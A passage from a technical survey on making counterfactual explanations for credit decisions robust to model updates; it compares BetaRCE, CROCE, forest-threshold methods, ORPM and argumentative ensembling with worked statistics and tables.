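| 32 | 0.985 | 0.942 | 0.911 |
| 31 | 0.955 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 30 | 0.924 | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| 29 | 0.894 | 0.795 | 0.775 |

A target of $\delta = 0.9$ therefore demands unanimity, and a target of 0.8 tolerates two refusals.

Requiring all 32 models to agree rejects many good counterfactuals. One that is valid under 95% of admissible models clearly should pass, but it does so only 19% of the time. With 100 models, the same test allows up to five failures, and that counterfactual passes 62% of the time. The larger ensemble also rejects bad candidates more reliably. A counterfactual that is valid under 85% of admissible models passes 0.16% of the time, compared with 0.55% for 32 models.

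Stępka and colleagues recommend using the smallest $k$ that can reach the target, because average robustness in their experiments did not seem to depend on $k$. But the smallest such $k$ always requires all the models to agree, so the search rejects many good candidates and the applicant may have to change more than necessary. A lender therefore has a reason to train more models if it can, even if average robustness stays the same.

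### How many models a target needs

The sample size for a unanimous vote has a simple formula. If $R(x')$ is below $\delta$, the chance that all $k$ models approve is below $\delta^k$. Setting $\delta^k = 1 - \alpha$ gives

$$\delta = (1-\alpha)^{1/k}, \qquad k = \frac{\log(1-\alpha)}{\log \delta}.$$

At 95% confidence, $k$ is close to $3/(1-\delta)$, so cutting the permitted failure rate $1-\delta$ by a factor of ten requires ten times as many models.

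| Target $\delta$, 95% confidence | No prior | Jeffreys prior | Rule behind the paper's printed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 18 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 38 | 71 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 191 | 367 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 1,920 | 3,687 |

The Jeffreys prior needs about a third fewer models because, before any model has voted, it gives a 20% chance that robustness exceeds 0.9, twice what a uniform prior gives. Its 95% figure is right on average if the robustness of the candidates follows the prior, while the 95% figure without a prior limits the error for any single candidate, wherever it came from. With 18 models, a counterfactual whose true robustness is exactly 0.9 wins every vote 15% of the time. With 32 models, it does so only 3.4% of the time, so the difference hardly matters for a target of 0.9.

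The last column needs some explanation. To help readers choose $k$, Stępka and colleagues print a table of the highest $\delta$ that each ensemble size can certify, and they say that it assumes the Jeffreys prior. For one model and $\alpha = 0.9$ the entry is 0.224, but the test as they define it gives 0.351. The printed number is $\sqrt{0.05}$. A uniform prior becomes Beta(2, 1) after one approval, and the probability that $r$ is below any value $t$ is then $t^2$, so $\sqrt{0.05}$ is the point with 5% of the distribution below it. The 5% arises from splitting the 10% between two tails, as one would for a two-sided interval. The other entries follow the same rule:

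$$\delta_{\max} = \left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/(k+1)}.$$

The slip is a safe one, because a lender that relies on the printed table will train about twice as many models as the stated test needs.

Estimating a vote share accurately takes far more models than showing that it is high. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) gives sample sizes for accurate estimates when training adds random noise to protect the people in the data. It measures disagreement at a point as $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of retrained models that predict one of the two classes. Disagreement is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they split evenly. With 5,000 retrainings, the paper's bound guarantees an error of at most 0.08 with 95% probability.

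That number is so large because the bound has to hold for every possible $p$, including an even split, where votes vary most. When nearly all the models agree, votes vary little, and a few hundred models give a fairly precise estimate of $p$.

However, no finite ensemble can show that no model disagrees. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) warns that estimates from a sample of near-best models understate the true predictive multiplicity. This is clearly true for measures such as ambiguity, which depend on whether any model disagrees. The privacy paper's estimate of disagreement is correct on average because it measures how common disagreement is. BetaRCE's bound also concerns how common refusals are. After 299 unanimous approvals, the lender can say that refusals are probably rarer than one in a hundred, but not that they are impossible.

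### The search, and how its results held up

BetaRCE adjusts a counterfactual that another method has produced. The user chooses that method for the qualities they want, such as changing few features or resembling real applicants. BetaRCE then looks for the point nearest to this base counterfactual that the base model classifies as approved and that passes the vote test. Vote counts change in jumps, so the search can't follow a gradient and uses an existing algorithm called Growing Spheres.

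The algorithm first draws random candidates from a large sphere around the base counterfactual. If any candidate passes, it halves the radius and draws again, until none passes. It then draws new candidates from successive shells, working outwards, and stops at the first shell where any pass, returning the closest one that does. Every candidate needs a prediction from each of the $k$ models, so a shell with 1,000 candidates would take 32,000 predictions from an ensemble of 32. The ensemble needs training only once, because the same models can check every applicant's counterfactuals.

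Stępka and colleagues tested the results on new models from the same source as the ensemble. In each of three cross-validation folds, they generated counterfactuals for 30 people and checked them against 30 newly trained networks. These are the figures for HELOC, with Growing Spheres also supplying the base counterfactuals.

| What varied | Robustness before BetaRCE | Target 0.8 | Target 0.9 | Distance from applicant, target 0.9 |
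|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.862 | 0.904 | 0.935 | 2.93 |
| Bootstrap sample | 0.794 | 0.833 | 0.880 | 4.50 |
| Seed | 0.752 | 0.826 | 0.902 | 2.91 |

The base counterfactuals lay at an average distance of 2.78. Making them robust to new seeds or architectures added little to that distance, but making them robust to the bootstrap added over 60% and still fell short of the target. RobX, an earlier method that uses only the base model, produced better counterfactuals on the same bootstrap test than BetaRCE did with its ensemble and statistical test, reaching 0.957 at a distance of 3.94. However, Stępka and colleagues chose favourable settings for RobX with robustness in mind, and in many other comparisons it moved the counterfactual much further than BetaRCE did.

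Stępka and colleagues call the bootstrap shortfall negligible and attribute it to the confidence level, which allows for occasional errors. That explanation is unconvincing. If 95% of the counterfactuals had a robustness of exactly 0.9, the minimum allowed, the other 5% would have to average only 0.5 to bring the overall average down to 0.880. Counterfactuals built for architecture changes scored 0.850 on a dataset of car evaluations, and with a different base method the average bootstrap result over several datasets was 0.847. Both are below 0.855, the lowest average possible under the same assumption, which would occur if the remaining 5% failed every time.

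Comparing the results with the target also understates the problem. After 32 approvals and no refusals, the mean of the Beta distribution is 0.985. If that distribution accurately described the counterfactuals that pass, about 1.5% of new models would refuse them, but 12% did on the HELOC bootstrap test.

### Why the search finds lucky candidates

The bound is valid for a candidate that the lender chose before looking at the votes, but BetaRCE uses the votes to choose the candidate. A point with a true robustness of 0.85 should fail a target of 0.9, yet it receives all 32 votes with probability $0.85^{32} \approx 0.0055$. If the search tried 1,000 such points and their votes were independent, the probability that at least one would receive all 32 votes is 99.6%.

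Real candidates are not independent, since a point that passes a model's check will usually have neighbours that pass too. A thousand points close together may therefore amount to only a few independent tries. With twenty independent tries, the probability that at least one passes by luck is about 10%, so the size of the effect depends on the search and the data. But the search clearly makes a lucky pass more likely, because it begins beside the base counterfactual, where candidates tend to be fragile, and stops at the first one that passes.

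The Jeffreys prior is the same wherever a point lies, but most points near the decision boundary have middling true rates of agreement, and some of them pass by luck. If the prior correctly described the candidates the search visits at each distance, selection would do no harm, because the Beta distribution would already allow for these lucky passes.

Engineers have studied the same problem under the name of the scenario approach. They want a design that satisfies a requirement under nearly all possible conditions, so they sample some conditions and find the best design that works in all of them. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) illustrates how this can fail. The region that satisfies every possible condition is a disc, and each sampled condition rules out everything beyond a line tangent to it. Five such lines leave a polygon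 whose corners stick out past the disc, and the optimiser picks one of those corners. Its solution satisfies all five sampled conditions but would violate a new one 20% of the time. The paper's remedy is to require the solution to satisfy each sampled condition with some room to spare. For recourse, a lender might accept a counterfactual only if every model gives it a probability of at least 0.6.

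For convex problems there is an exact way to account for the selection. As *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) explains, the best solution depends on at most $d$ of the sampled conditions, where $d$ is the number of quantities the optimiser can adjust, and the proof counts the possible subsets of conditions that could have determined it. In the standard result, the chance that the chosen solution fails for more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of conditions is at most

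$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

for $N$ samples. With $d = 1$ this is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the same as for a candidate fixed in advance. That covers the loan example, where only savings vary and the search simply returns the highest of the models' thresholds. With two adjustable features, a target of 0.9 takes 46 models instead of 29. With the 23 features of HELOC it takes about 310.

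The theorem would apply to logistic regression, because the points that a set of linear models all approve form a convex region. The region a neural network approves can have any shape. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) and *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* (2019) both explain that, for nonconvex problems, one can assess a solution's robustness only after finding it, so no sample size fixed in advance is enough.

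A symmetry argument gives a rough idea of how much selection matters in BetaRCE's own results. It is approximate because it assumes the search always finds the closest point that all the models accept. The argument starts with 33 trained models, one of which is set aside at random to represent the updated model. That model rejects the counterfactual found with the other 32 only if adding it to the ensemble would have forced the search to go further. The failure rate is the average number of models, out of the 33, whose removal would let the search stop sooner, divided by 33. With one such model, the failure rate is 3%. The 12% failure rate on the HELOC bootstrap test corresponds to about four such models, and the 6.5% rate for architecture changes to about two.

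The argument also explains why the failure rate can't get as low as the Beta distribution's 1.5%. Whenever the ensemble makes the search move at all, at least one model determines where the counterfactual stops, so the failure rate can't be much below 3%.

### Testing on models that took no part in the search

The lender can fix this by keeping some models out of the search. It searches with one ensemble, picks a counterfactual, and then tests only that counterfactual on the reserved models. The simple formulas are valid for this second test, so if all 29 reserved models approve the counterfactual, its robustness is at least 0.9 with 95% confidence. The lender can use the same reserved set for every applicant, as long as nobody uses it to guide a search.

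Many counterfactuals would fail. One with a true robustness of 0.88, the HELOC bootstrap average, would be accepted by all 29 fresh models only 2.5% of the time. The lender would have to search for more robust counterfactuals or promise less. If 88 of 100 reserved models approved, the lender could tell the applicant that at least 82% of comparable models would probably accept her, which is more useful than a false promise of 90%.

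Repeatedly adjusting a counterfactual after it fails and retesting it on the same reserved models turns them into a second search ensemble. A lender can allow itself a few attempts by dividing the permitted error among them. For up to five candidates at a target of 0.9, with a 1% error for each, it needs 44 reserved models, all of which must accept the candidate. After a failure, the search may use only the fact that the previous candidate failed, not which models rejected it.

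Alternatively, the lender can make the search ensemble large enough to cover every candidate. If the list of $C$ candidates is fixed before the voting, the chance that any candidate below the target gets a unanimous vote is at most $C\delta^k$, however strongly the votes are correlated. With a thousand candidates and $\delta = 0.9$, the lender needs 94 models for 95% confidence. The required ensemble grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, and *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* proves a similar result for estimating disagreement at many points at once. For Growing Spheres, the list would have to include every candidate the algorithm might have drawn under some other outcome of the votes, so a reserved set is easier to justify.

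### One update can fail many people

Even a valid bound applies to only one explanation at a time. Suppose a lender gives recourse to 1,000 people and each counterfactual has a robustness of exactly 0.9. On average, 100 of them fail after an update. If the failures were independent, the number would nearly always be between 70 and 130. But one update in ten could also invalidate all 1,000 counterfactuals while the rest invalidate none. BetaRCE gives applicants the same guarantee in both cases.

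Counterfactuals that a single model change can affect tend to fail together. When the savings threshold rises from £5,000 to £5,200, everyone with a similar file whom the lender told to save £5,050 is refused at once. In general, if person $i$'s counterfactual has robustness $R_i$, the individual figures determine only that

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_i (1-R_i)\Big) \;\le\; \Pr[\text{all stay valid}] \;\le\; \min_i R_i.$$

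For the 1,000 applicants, that is anywhere from 0 to 0.9. The work on dropout and Rashomon sets raises the related concern that arbitrarily choosing one model can systematically exclude some people from important opportunities. Here, those people would be applicants who had done what the lender told them to do.

Shared models also make the published results look more precise than they are. For the HELOC bootstrap test, Stępka and colleagues report a standard error of 0.006, which is what 2,700 independent checks would give. But the checks involve only 90 people and 90 models, and the 30 people in each fold are all checked against the same 30 models. If some of those models each reject many people, the true uncertainty is larger.

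The lender already has the votes it needs to measure joint failure. They form a grid with a row for each applicant and a column for each model. BetaRCE examines each row separately, but each column shows how much of the outstanding recourse a single update could invalidate. The lender can set a limit, such as 5%, and count how many reserved models stay within it. If all 29 of 29 do, the lender can be 95% confident that at least nine in ten updates from the same source would too. The formula is the same as for a single counterfactual, but applied to the whole set of explanations.

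This check matters most when many people receive advice based on the same ensemble. If its 32 models all happen to be lenient in some region, the search will send many applicants there, and their bounds will all be wrong for the same reason. Training a separate ensemble for each applicant would spread the errors out, but the lender would have to pay to retrain its models thousands of times, which costs much more than the column check on reserved models.

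### The source of the next model

All of these calculations assume that the updated model is another draw from the distribution that produced the ensemble. This assumption can fail, for example, when a lender trains bootstrap models and then replaces its old records with new ones. The bound then applies to another draw from the original distribution but not necessarily to the updated model, and the number of votes has no bearing on how much the two differ.

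With 3,000 unanimous bootstrap models, the lower bound rises to 0.999, but it still applies only to bootstrap models. Such a high bound can make it harder to notice that a new architecture is not covered. Stępka and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilistic bounds do not hold for kinds of change outside the admissible set, although in their tests the counterfactuals often survived such changes fairly well.

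Selecting among updates breaks the assumption too. Suppose the lender trains ten candidate replacements from the same source as the ensemble and deploys the strictest, meaning the one that approves the fewest doubtful applicants. The deployed model is then no longer an ordinary draw from that source. If a counterfactual has a robustness of 0.9 and the ten models' decisions are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one model rejects it. The lender is likely to deploy one that does, because it picks the strictest. To keep the bound meaningful, the lender would have to include this selection in its definition of an admissible model, by training ten models for each ensemble member and keeping the strictest.

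## Finding a counterfactual that the ensemble accepts

BetaRCE tests its candidates one at a time, and a failed vote doesn't show where to look next. A map of where the models agree would make the search easier. CROCE, a method by Kostrzewa and colleagues, builds such a map from the training data before any applicant asks for advice.

### Learning where the models agree

CROCE first trains 40 models on bootstrap samples. For each training record, it computes the models' mean probability of approval, which serves as a consensus score $s$.

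It then has to learn what records look like at each level of consensus. For this it uses a normalizing flow, a model that learns the distribution of a dataset. A flow takes random draws $z$ from a simple bell-shaped distribution $p_z$ and learns a reversible transformation $f$ that stretches and bends them until they resemble the real records. Because $f$ is reversible, there is an exact formula for the density at any record:

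$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\big(f^{-1}(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term measures how typical the matching draw is, and the second corrects for how much the transformation stretched or squeezed the space around it. A conditional flow takes an extra input, here the consensus $s$, so one trained flow can give $p(x \mid s)$, the density of records at any chosen level of agreement.

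When an applicant with file $x_0$ asks for advice, CROCE solves

$$\min_{x',\; s \in [\gamma, 1]} \; \|x' - x_0\|_1 + \lambda\,\big[\,q - \log p(x' \mid s)\,\big]^+.$$

The first term is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the features. The bracket with the plus sign counts as zero when its content is negative. Since $q$ is the median log-density of the training records, the penalty disappears once the counterfactual is at least as typical as the median training record. The search starts at $x' = x_0$ and $s = \gamma$ and takes 2,000 small gradient steps, updating $x'$ and $s$ together. After each step, it moves $s$ back into the permitted range if necessary. The setting $\gamma$ is a minimum mean probability, not a vote share. It appears only as a limit on $s$, so a lender can change it without retraining the flow.

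The objective doesn't include any model's prediction. After training the flow, CROCE uses neither the ensemble nor the base model again, even to check the final point it returns. That point can therefore have a high density at consensus 0.9 without having a consensus of 0.9. The records that score exactly 0.9 lie on a thin surface, which a smooth flow has to blur into a band, and a point at the edge of the band may have a lower true score. The blurring is probably worst at consensus levels that few training records reach.

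Kostrzewa and colleagues acknowledge that validity depends on a well-calibrated flow and has no formal guarantee. The base model nearly always assigned the counterfactual the desired class, but with logistic regression on a diabetes dataset, 1.2% of the counterfactuals failed at $\gamma = 0.9$. Checking the counterfactual would take only 40 predictions per applicant, and if the mean prediction was too low, the lender could raise $\gamma$ and search again. The entropic-risk algorithm of Noorani and colleagues includes such a check and returns an error if the counterfactual fails.

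To test CROCE, Kostrzewa and colleagues split each dataset five times into training records (40%), a pool of new records (40%) and test cases (20%). They compared it with BetaRCE, RobX and PPCEF, which, like CROCE, uses a flow to find realistic counterfactuals but does not use consensus. The table shows the results on HELOC with a neural network as the base model. The last two columns give the average share of 30 retrained models that accepted the counterfactual.

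| Method | L1 distance | Retrained on old and new records | Retrained on new records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 1.792 | 0.795 | 0.654 |
| BetaRCE | 1.859 | 0.927 | 0.792 |
| RobX, most robust setting | 3.346 | 0.999 | 0.968 |
| CROCE, $\gamma = 0.7$ | 2.195 | 0.985 | 0.929 |
| CROCE, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 2.555 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| CROCE, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 3.245 | 0.999 | 0.977 |

Replacing all the records was the harder test, as the averaging calculation for bootstrap samples suggested. In that test, raising $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.8 added 0.36 to the distance and 3.7 percentage points to robustness. Raising it again to 0.9 added almost twice as much distance but only 1.1 points to robustness.

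BetaRCE aimed for a robustness of 0.9 and reached 0.792, but its target applies only to models from the same source as its own ensemble. CROCE also had the advantage of moving people 18% further, even at its mildest setting in the table, which uses $\lambda = 5$. Distance doesn't explain the whole difference, because with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.7$ CROCE reached a robustness of 0.884 at a distance of 1.62, making it both more robust than BetaRCE and closer. The distance measure somewhat favours CROCE. In straight-line distance, its counterfactuals at $\gamma = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 5$ are 41% further away than BetaRCE's, because it concentrates its changes in fewer features.

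With logistic regression as the base model, PPCEF's counterfactuals on HELOC survived only about 42% of retrainings, although a point on the boundary of a typical model should survive about half the time. The likely reason is the selection effect that also occurred with BetaRCE. A search for the nearest approved point favours places where this particular model happens to approve points more readily than a typical model would.

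### Raising the threshold inside a random forest

Random forests show the same effect more clearly, and they also offer a remedy. A forest decides by a majority vote of its trees. Each tree learns from its own bootstrap sample and considers a random selection of features at each split. If the lender retrains the forest on unchanged data, the new trees come from the same random process as the old ones. *Don't Explain Noise* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2022) therefore treats the existing trees as a sample of the future ones, so the lender already has its ensemble and doesn't need to train anything.

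Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a newly trained tree approves $x$. A new forest of $N$ trees approves whenever more than half of them do, so

$$\Pr[\text{new forest approves } x] \;\ge\; \Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(N, p(x)) > N/2\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(N, p)$ is the number of approvals among $N$ independent trees. For 100 trees, the right-hand side reaches 95% when $p(x)$ is about 0.586. Forel and colleagues replace the unknown $p(x)$ with the share of existing trees that approve. The lender then looks for the nearest point that 59 of its 100 trees approve, instead of the usual 50. Any method for finding counterfactuals in a forest can do this by changing one number.

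The required share is much lower than the vote shares in BetaRCE because the future model is a majority vote of 100 trees, which smooths out their individual differences. But 59 votes from a sample of trees give only an estimate of $p(x)$. With a uniform prior on $p(x)$, they imply a chance of about 91% that the next forest gives the counterfactual the desired class. The actual chance is lower because the search tends to select points that received extra votes by luck. Forel and colleagues therefore offer a second version that adds a margin for sampling error. A one-sided 95% margin would raise the requirement to about 67 trees.

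In their experiments, retraining a forest often invalidated ordinary counterfactuals. On each of eight datasets, they generated 200 counterfactuals for forests of 100 trees, using an exact solver that always finds the nearest one. They then retrained each forest on the same data, changing only the random numbers. On COMPAS, 92% of the counterfactuals stayed valid, but only 35% did on German Credit and 17% on Spambase, a dataset for detecting junk email. The figure was below 50% on five of the eight datasets, so most of the counterfactuals there depended on the randomness of one training run.

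Using 400 trees instead of 100 hardly changed the results. A larger forest has a steadier boundary, but the nearest counterfactual is also closer to it. A larger forest does allow a lower threshold, about 54% of the trees for the same 95% target.

The adjusted threshold produced robust counterfactuals on every dataset except Spambase, which needed the extra margin, and it usually moved them only slightly farther from the original inputs. Results were similar when new records arrived before retraining. Forel and colleagues conclude that a forest's randomness threatens explanations more than additional data does, though a large change in the applicant population could easily make new data the greater threat.

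In these experiments, requiring counterfactuals to be realistic made people change more without making the advice reliable. Similarly, PPCEF's counterfactuals on HELOC were more realistic than BetaRCE's but less robust. Both findings count against the hope, raised by the work of Pawelczyk and colleagues, that data support can replace agreement between models.

The method requires trees that are trained independently of one another, so it doesn't cover boosting, where each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The theoretical guarantees also require base learners whose approval regions are convex, such as trees with a single split, but the trees in the experiments had up to four levels of splits.

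### Satisfying the least favourable model

A lender that might replace its logistic regression with a neural network or a decision tree faces candidates that have much less in common than the trees of one forest. An average over them can hide a refusal by the very model it ends up choosing. ORPM, which Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, introduces, accepts any finite set of models and concentrates on the worst one:

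$$\min_{x} \; \max_{k} \; \ell_k(x) \qquad \text{subject to} \quad c(x_0, x) \le b.$$

As before, $\ell_k$ is the loss of model $k$. The function $c$ measures the effort the change requires, and $b$ is the most effort the person can make. BetaRCE and CROCE minimise the distance for a fixed level of agreement, whereas ORPM seeks the most agreement within a fixed distance. Jabbari's models are alternatives that a lender could use today, so the result applies to future updates only if the set includes models like those the lender may adopt.

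ORPM treats the problem as a game between a player who proposes counterfactuals and an adversary who puts weights $w_k$ on the models. The weights start equal. In each round, a solver finds the point $x_t$ within the change budget that has the lowest weighted loss $\sum_k w_k \ell_k(x)$. The adversary then multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta \ell_k(x_t)}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Models with higher loss on the last proposal therefore count for more in the next round.

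In the earlier example with five models, suppose that A, B and C are the only allowed points. At B, four models give a probability of approval of 0.95 and the fifth gives 0.40, while at C all five give 0.70. With a loss of $1 - p_k$, the first round chooses B, whose average loss is 0.16. If $\eta = 1$, the first four models' weights grow by a factor of $e^{0.05} \approx 1.05$ and the fifth's by $e^{0.6} \approx 1.82$. After rescaling, the fifth model's weight has risen from 0.20 to 0.30.

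| Round | Weight of the refusing model | Weighted loss at B | Weighted loss at C | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.30 | B |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 | B |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.30 | B |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.30 | C |

The losses at A are all at least 0.45, so A is never chosen. At C all the losses are equal, so the weights stop changing and the game stays at C. The gradient of entropic risk also weights each model by the exponential of its loss, but it uses only the losses at the current point, while ORPM's weights build up over the rounds.

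Jabbari proves a bound on how far the game is from equilibrium. For $K$ models with losses between 0 and 1, $T$ rounds and a suitable step size,

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{T}} + \bar\epsilon.$$

The gap is the total that the two sides could still gain by changing their strategies. Going from 6 models to 24 takes only 1.8 times as many rounds to reach the same value of the first term. But bringing that term down to 0.005, the target in the experiments, would take about 500,000 rounds for 24 models. The lender doesn't need such precision, because a counterfactual only has to get past each model's threshold. Outside the Give Me Some Credit dataset, going from 200 rounds to 1,000 changed the share of successful counterfactuals in only 3 of 135 settings.

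The term $\bar\epsilon$ is the average amount by which the solver missed the best possible response to the weights. For linear models with a suitable loss, the weighted problem is convex and a solver can bound this error. For decision trees, ORPM uses integer programming, which also gives a bound, though sometimes a loose one. For neural networks, ORPM uses a local solver that may stop at a mediocre point without indicating that a better one exists. The theorem then gives no assurance, so the support for using ORPM on neural networks is experimental.

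Even with a perfect solver, the bound applies to a random choice among all the proposals $x_1, \dots, x_T$, not to any single one. Jabbari gives an example with two possible counterfactuals and two models, where each counterfactual fully satisfies one model and fails the other. A coin toss between the two has an expected loss of one half under either model, whereas either counterfactual alone is certain to fail under one of them. But an applicant receives only one counterfactual, so one of the models will still reject her. In convex problems, the average of the proposals does at least as well as the random choice, so the lender can issue the average instead. For trees, ORPM returns the best single proposal it found.

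### What makes models hard to satisfy together

Jabbari counts a counterfactual as successful only if every model in the set approves it. Sets that mixed linear models with neural networks usually had lower success rates than sets with only one type of model, and larger sets usually did worse than smaller ones. To find out why, Jabbari also computed how many people could satisfy each model separately. The table shows the results for German Credit, with a budget of 2 standard deviations.

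| Requirement | 24 linear models | 12 decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy one model, averaged over the set | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Satisfy every model, with separate advice for each | 64.4% | 94.5% |
| Satisfy every model with the same advice | 57.2% | 53.4% |
| ORPM's success rate | 57.1% | 53.4% |

With linear models, the main obstacle is the strictest model, which many people can't satisfy within the budget even on its own. The trees are easy to satisfy separately but require conflicting changes. ORPM comes very close to what is possible in both cases, so a better algorithm would hardly help. Raising the budget to 3 standard deviations does help, increasing the success rate for the trees to 90.9%. But on a dataset for predicting incomes above $50,000, ORPM's success rate with 12 trees was 43.5% at budgets of both 5 and 10, which suggests that for many people no counterfactual is accepted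 by all 12 trees.

These conflicts can affect some groups more than others. On Give Me Some Credit, with 12 trees and a budget of 1, the success rate for people under 40 was 6.7 percentage points lower than for older people when they had to satisfy one tree, and 29.5 points lower when the same advice had to satisfy all 12. The gap for satisfying all the trees was 16.4 points with 6 trees and 33.5 with 24, so a lender that enlarges its ensemble for safety may leave mainly younger applicants without usable advice.

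New models may reject a counterfactual that every model in the ensemble accepts. Jabbari compared ORPM with a method that finds the nearest point accepted by 12 neural networks, then tested both on 50 new networks. On COMPAS with a budget of 3, each method satisfied all 12 original networks for 92% of people. ORPM's advice also satisfied all 50 new networks for 90% of people, while the nearest point did so for none. Across all six datasets, the nearest point satisfied all 50 new networks for at most 2% of people.

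The difference comes from the margin. The nearest acceptable point lies on the boundary of at least one network, while ORPM uses its remaining budget to move away from all the boundaries. A direct search for the largest worst-case margin also reached 90% on COMPAS, so the improvement is due more to the objective than to the game.

These figures are much stricter than a vote share. If each new model has a 98% chance of accepting a counterfactual, 50 independent models will all accept it only 36% of the time, although an applicant who faces just one of them runs little risk. Still, ORPM's counterfactuals can transfer badly. On German Credit, also with a budget of 3, its success rate fell from 94% on the original networks to 20% on the new ones. In a separate test with linear models on Give Me Some Credit, it fell from 100% to zero, while ElliCE, a method that protects against a whole region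 of model parameters, reached 99%.

### When no counterfactual satisfies every model

If the models' approval regions have no point in common, minimising the worst loss can select a bad counterfactual. Suppose the five-model example has a fourth point, D, to which every model gives a probability of 0.45, and the applicant can reach only B and D. The worst probability is 0.40 at B and 0.45 at D, so the worst-case rule picks D, which all five models reject, over B, which four of them approve. Entropic risk with $\theta = 10$ is 0.44 at B and 0.55 at D, so it picks B, but with a very large $\theta$ it would pick D. When no available point has unanimous approval, a lender would do better to maximise the vote share, weighted by how likely each kind of update is, because an applicant needs the approval of only one future model.

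If the lender instead uses several models together to make its decisions, it must settle both the decision and the advice, and the models may disagree on either. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling*, start with one counterfactual from each model and choose a set of models and counterfactuals that are consistent with one another.

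A counterfactual generated for one model in the ensemble often fails under another, even when both models rejected the applicant. The obvious approach, offering the counterfactuals of every model in the majority, can therefore include some that other majority models reject. Keeping only the counterfactuals that every model in the majority accepts solves this problem, but often leaves none to offer.

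Argumentative ensembling uses a branch of logic that studies which arguments one can reasonably hold together when some of them conflict. It treats every model and every counterfactual as an argument. Two models attack each other if they reach different decisions about the applicant. A model and a counterfactual attack each other if the counterfactual would not change that model's decision. Each model and its own counterfactual support each other. A set of arguments is acceptable if no members attack each other and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks a member. The method returns the largest acceptable set. If the lender ranks all the models equally, this amounts to finding the largest group of models that make the same decision and whose counterfactuals would each change the decision of every model in the group.

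The lender can also rank the models, for example by accuracy, so that a model can't attack a higher-ranked one. Jiang and colleagues work through a case with five models, where the first three refuse the applicant and the other two approve. The first and second models reject each other's counterfactuals, and the second also rejects the third's, so none of their counterfactuals is valid for all three. If all five models ranked equally, the first and third would form one acceptable pair, and the fourth and fifth would form another.

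The accuracy ranking breaks the tie. One of the approving models has an accuracy of 87%, against 85% for the first model and 86% for the third, so neither can attack it back. The second model also has 87% and can attack back, but it conflicts with the other two models that refused the applicant. The two approving models are therefore selected, and she gets the loan although three of the five models refused her. The outcome depends on accuracy differences of one or two percentage points, which may be due to chance on a modest test set.

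Jiang and colleagues tested the method on neural networks of five sizes. The table shows their results on HELOC, COMPAS and a credit-risk dataset for sets of 30 models with equal ranks.

| | HELOC | COMPAS | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote: average validity of its counterfactuals within the majority | 62% | 53% | 73% |
| Majority vote: people for whom no counterfactual satisfied the whole majority | 41% | 56% | 70% |
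| Argumentative ensembling: share of models kept | 46% | 31% | 55% |
| Argumentative ensembling: same decision as the majority | 98.2% | 99.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, majority vote | 71.8% | 85.9% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy, argumentative ensembling | 71.6% | 86.2% | 68.3% |

Argumentative ensembling always returned a counterfactual, and every model it kept accepted that counterfactual. However, its decision differed from the majority's for a few people, and its accuracy on the credit-risk data was 2.7 points lower. Ranking the models by accuracy recovered the lost accuracy, but the decision then matched the majority's for only 85% of people. An applicant whom most of the models approve could also be refused because the approving models often reject one another's counterfactuals, which would be hard to justify to her.

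Both methods choose only among the 30 counterfactuals they receive, so the majority method's high failure rates don't rule out a counterfactual that the whole majority would accept. A search for new points, like ORPM's, might have found one, so it makes sense to try that before discarding any models.

*Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025) presents an extended version of the method and compares four definitions of an acceptable set. Some of these definitions allow a set of counterfactuals without any of the models they came from, even when those models disagree about the applicant. If several acceptable sets tie for the largest, the extended version picks one at random, so two people with identical files could receive opposite decisions. The 2024 experiments avoided this by breaking ties in favour of the majority.

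The perfect agreement on HELOC should be treated with caution as a forecast of whether a counterfactual will survive a model update, because it covers less than half of the models and the method reached it by dropping the ones that disagreed. If the next model resembles one of the dropped models, the advice may fail. A lender that uses argumentative ensembling for its decisions can still run the chosen counterfactual through all 30 models and tell the applicant how many accept it.

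## Agreement across models about which features matter

A lender can check feature attributions only by seeing whether they are similar across its models. Unlike a counterfactual, an attribution can't pass or fail, and there is no record of the true reasons to compare it with.

Suppose three equally accurate models reject an applicant. Their average predicted probability of approval is 0.80 across all applicants and lower for her. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, divides that gap among her features. It fills in her feature values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each value changes the prediction.

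| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Existing debt | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.26 | −0.18 |
| Income | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Her probability of approval | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Every feature counts against her in every model, so the signs agree, but no two models rank the features in the same order. Any two models' top two features overlap by two-thirds on average, and the contribution of debt ranges from 0.08 to 0.26 across the models.

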